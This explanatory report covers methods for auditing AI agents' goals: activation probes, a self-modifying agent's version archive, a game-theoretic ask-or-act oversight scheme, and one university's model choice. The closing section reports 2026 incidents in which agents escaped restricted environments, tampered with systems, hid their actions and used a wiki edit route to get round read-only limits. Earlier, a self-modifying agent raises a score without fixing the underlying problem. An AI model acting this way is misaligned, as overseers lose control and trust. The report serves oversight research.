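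*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines this approach with a look inside the model. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to reach a marked square on a fully visible grid. The researchers compared each move with the shortest route. On average, the agent chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It did so every time on open grids and 67% of the time in the densest mazes. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that the agent has a different goal, because it may have failed to find the shortest route.

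The agent handled a key well when it needed one to open a door. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An auditor watching those runs might conclude that collecting keys was one of the agent's goals, when it may only have been a habit.

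The researchers wanted to distinguish wrong goals from wrong beliefs, so they trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations what the model believed each square contained. The probe was correct about 70% of the time, and it usually placed the agent and its destination within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been correct on the map the probe recovered. This suggests that the agent often had the right goal but an imprecise idea of the grid.

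The evidence for that reading is limited. Some mistakes would fit an inaccurate map by chance. The real grid also accounted for the agent's moves slightly better than the recovered map did (87% against 83%), although the researchers think this is partly because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. The agent's choices changed only when they altered the activations in every layer at once. The probe can therefore recover the information, but nobody has shown that the model uses it in that form.

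Another probe was used to predict the agent's planned moves. Once the model had finished reasoning, the probe identified the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe applied to activations from before the reasoning predicted the next five moves correctly in 7% of cases. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but too low for an overseer to rely on for warning of where an agent is going.

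The main obstacle to using this method on an agent that invents its own goals is the need for labelled examples. The researchers set the destination themselves, so they could label every example they trained the probe on. Nobody has such labels for goals a model might come up with while working in an office folder. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which customers who rent a model from a company normally don't have.

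### Tracing a change back to its source

A good record can show how an agent came to behave as it does, even if nobody can identify its goals. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. The agent changes the tools and working methods around its language model, but the model stays the same.

In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an earlier version from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That version examines logs of its own performance on a coding test, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its program. The system tests the copy and adds it to the archive if it still works and can edit code. The best version solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a standard coding test, compared with 20% for the original.

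The archive forms a family tree of versions. A reviewer who distrusts a tool in the latest version can trace its ancestors back to the one that introduced the tool, read what that version set out to do, compare the scores before and after, and restart from an earlier point. A reviewer who checked only the final version would not see that two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

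Versions 6 and 24 were both meant to make file edits more precise, but they solved 23.3% and 40.5% of the problems, respectively. The appendix appears to swap their proposals, which a reader can catch because it also includes the code for version 6. The code for a change is much more useful to an auditor than a description of it.

The agents can't modify the archive or the rule for choosing parents. If they could, no one could trust the record. Zhang and colleagues also ran everything in isolated environments with time limits. But the archive leaves out versions that failed to run or lost the ability to edit code. Someone investigating whether an agent had tried something forbidden would want to see those too.

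An agent's family tree doesn't show what goal its changes were meant to serve. In this system the goal was fixed as a higher test score, and the system chose only how to pursue it. Even with a fixed goal, the project reported a case in which an agent improved its result on a measure without fixing the problem the measure was supposed to detect. A reviewer who looked only at scores would have counted that as progress, so someone also has to read the changes.

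### Teaching an agent when to ask

The substitutes so far help a reviewer after the agent has acted. An agent that asks first gives its overseer a chance to intervene. In Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, an agent and an overseer make simultaneous choices at each step. The agent either acts or asks, and the overseer either trusts it or checks:

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer checks |
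|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The overseer can replace the action or stop the agent |

The overseer can intervene only if the agent asks, so safety depends on whether it asks. Training encourages asking by giving the agent and overseer the same reward. In the first experiment, they lose 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 if the agent asks and another 0.1 if the overseer checks. Ignoring effects on later steps, a check that reliably prevents harm is worth the 0.2 points lost whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

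In that experiment, the researchers added lava to a grid after the agent had learned its route. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know where the agent was going, and could only substitute a random safe move. After training, the agent reached its destination without entering the lava, with the agent asking and the overseer checking on about 28% of steps.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, the overseer can't end up worse off when the agent gains by acting instead of asking. If both receive the same reward, this is true almost by definition. The theorem is more useful as a specification for designers than as evidence about existing agents, whose incentives may be quite different.

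The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks, each missing something important, such as a request to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without naming an amount. Two copies of Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized language model from 2025, learned to play the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at an average of 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human checked at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

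The results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but they provide little evidence about human overseers. A person may be asleep, or may stop reading requests after approving dozens of them. The researchers also decided which steps were risky, and they designed the tasks so that a question the overseer checked always led to a safe step.

Even a low rate of unnecessary questions could become tiring. Suppose 10 steps in 1,000 are risky. At the average rates, the agent would ask about all 10 risky steps and about 39 of the 990 safe ones, so about four in five of its questions would be unnecessary. In the training run with the most unnecessary questions, the agent asked at 19.3% of safe steps, which would be about 190 of the 990.

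The reward in the grid experiment penalises unsafe actions regardless of where the agent is trying to go, so the same penalty could apply to an agent that chooses its own goals. But somebody still has to list the unsafe actions in advance. If opening the salary file isn't on the list, the penalty gives the agent no reason to ask about it.

It would help more if the agent asked about the goal itself before starting, for example, "I plan to compare staff costs between departments, which means opening the salary file. Should I?" If the owner agrees, the reviewer can judge the rest of the run against the approved goal, much as if the owner had assigned the task. The owner answers once for each goal instead of once for each risky step. This works only if the agent describes its plan accurately and asks again when the plan changes, so the reviewer still needs the log.

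### Why a university chose a model that did little

An organisation can also decide which outcomes it will not accept and test for those. Kozachek and Srivastava describe how their university chose a model to advise applicants. Data-protection rules and a preference for European models with publicly available weights had narrowed the field. The main examples were Apertus 8B and Mistral-Small, which were hard to tell apart on paper.

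Apertus and Mistral-Small behaved very differently in the test folders. Apertus was the most productive of the ten models, but most of what it wrote was filler. Mistral-Small produced something in 3.3% of its open-ended runs. It wrote no filler and no file that contradicted the records. It also issued no invalid commands and had the lowest rate of boundary probing of all ten models. When it had no task, it often wrote that it needed an instruction.

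The university counted contradictory files, boundary probing and invalid commands as failures, and filler as a drawback. It gave no credit for the amount of output, because the practitioners had found little substance in most of the files. Mistral-Small ranked first by that standard, and the university now runs it on its own platform.

The choice is sensible for an institution that fears wrong information more than inactivity. But a program that did nothing would also have made no errors, and Mistral-Small produced something in only about 6 of its 180 open-ended runs. Even if all six files were accurate, the true error rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. The runs are good evidence that the model rarely produces anything without a task, but they provide very little evidence about the accuracy of what it writes.

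The job also differs from the test. A model that waits for instructions in a silent test folder will constantly receive them from applicants on the job, and some of those instructions will be confused or badly worded. The earlier comparison of environments showed that a model's habits in one folder can be a poor guide to its habits in another.

Changing the model can also change how an agent behaves. Kozachek and Srivastava repeated one of their open-ended tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of Sonnet 4. In 6 of 15 runs, the newer model left a file that contradicted the records, compared with 2 of 15 for the older one. The samples are small, and the researchers had to run the newer model through different software, but an organisation shouldn't assume that its approval of one version covers the next. Retesting one model in one folder costs about $3 and takes around two hours.

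### Exploration or persistence in the 2026 incidents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had gone well beyond their limits during internal tests. An agent might do this because it explores whatever it finds, or because it keeps looking for a way to finish an assigned task after something blocks it. Clearer tasks and permission to give up should reduce this persistence, but they would do less to prevent exploration.

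The published accounts mostly point to persistence. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the companies largely blamed operational mistakes that left agents with internet access, and tasks so difficult or impossible that they drove agents to cheat. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes agents that escaped restricted environments, worked together and tampered with OpenAI's systems, in events that ended with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some agents tried to hide what they were doing, which is alarming but fits either explanation.

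A case involving a German programming wiki is harder to classify. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were retrieving information from the web for timed tasks. OpenAI had meant to let them read websites but not write to them. The agents found they could edit the wiki, turned it into a message board, and kept posting after its administrator started deleting their pages. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

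The agents had an assigned task, so this isn't a clear example of a self-generated goal. Public accounts don't establish whether they found the editing function while looking for a faster way to finish or while trying things unrelated to the task. It's also unclear from these accounts whether swapping messages helped the agents retrieve information or became a separate activity.

OpenAI could investigate by rerunning the agents in a sealed copy of the same environment. If they left the wiki alone when the task was easy and had no time limit, that would suggest persistence. If they still edited it, or did so with no task, exploration would be the more likely explanation. The original logs could also show whether the first edit came before or after the agents ran into difficulty. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and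 details of the agent's tools for investigators, who would need all three here.

Agents' written reasoning may become less useful for auditing them. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

Published incidents are also a selected sample. OpenAI told Engadget that it had not disclosed the wiki case because it resembled others it had already shared. Fortune (2026) later reported on more affected websites and noted that outside researchers, not the company, had revealed the full scale of the problem. Nobody can calculate from such reports how often agents exceed their limits or what share of cases began with exploration.

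METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, scores overreach by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope. An agent that read the salary file after its owner wrote "Do what you want" would be hard to place on that scale, because the owner never set a scope.
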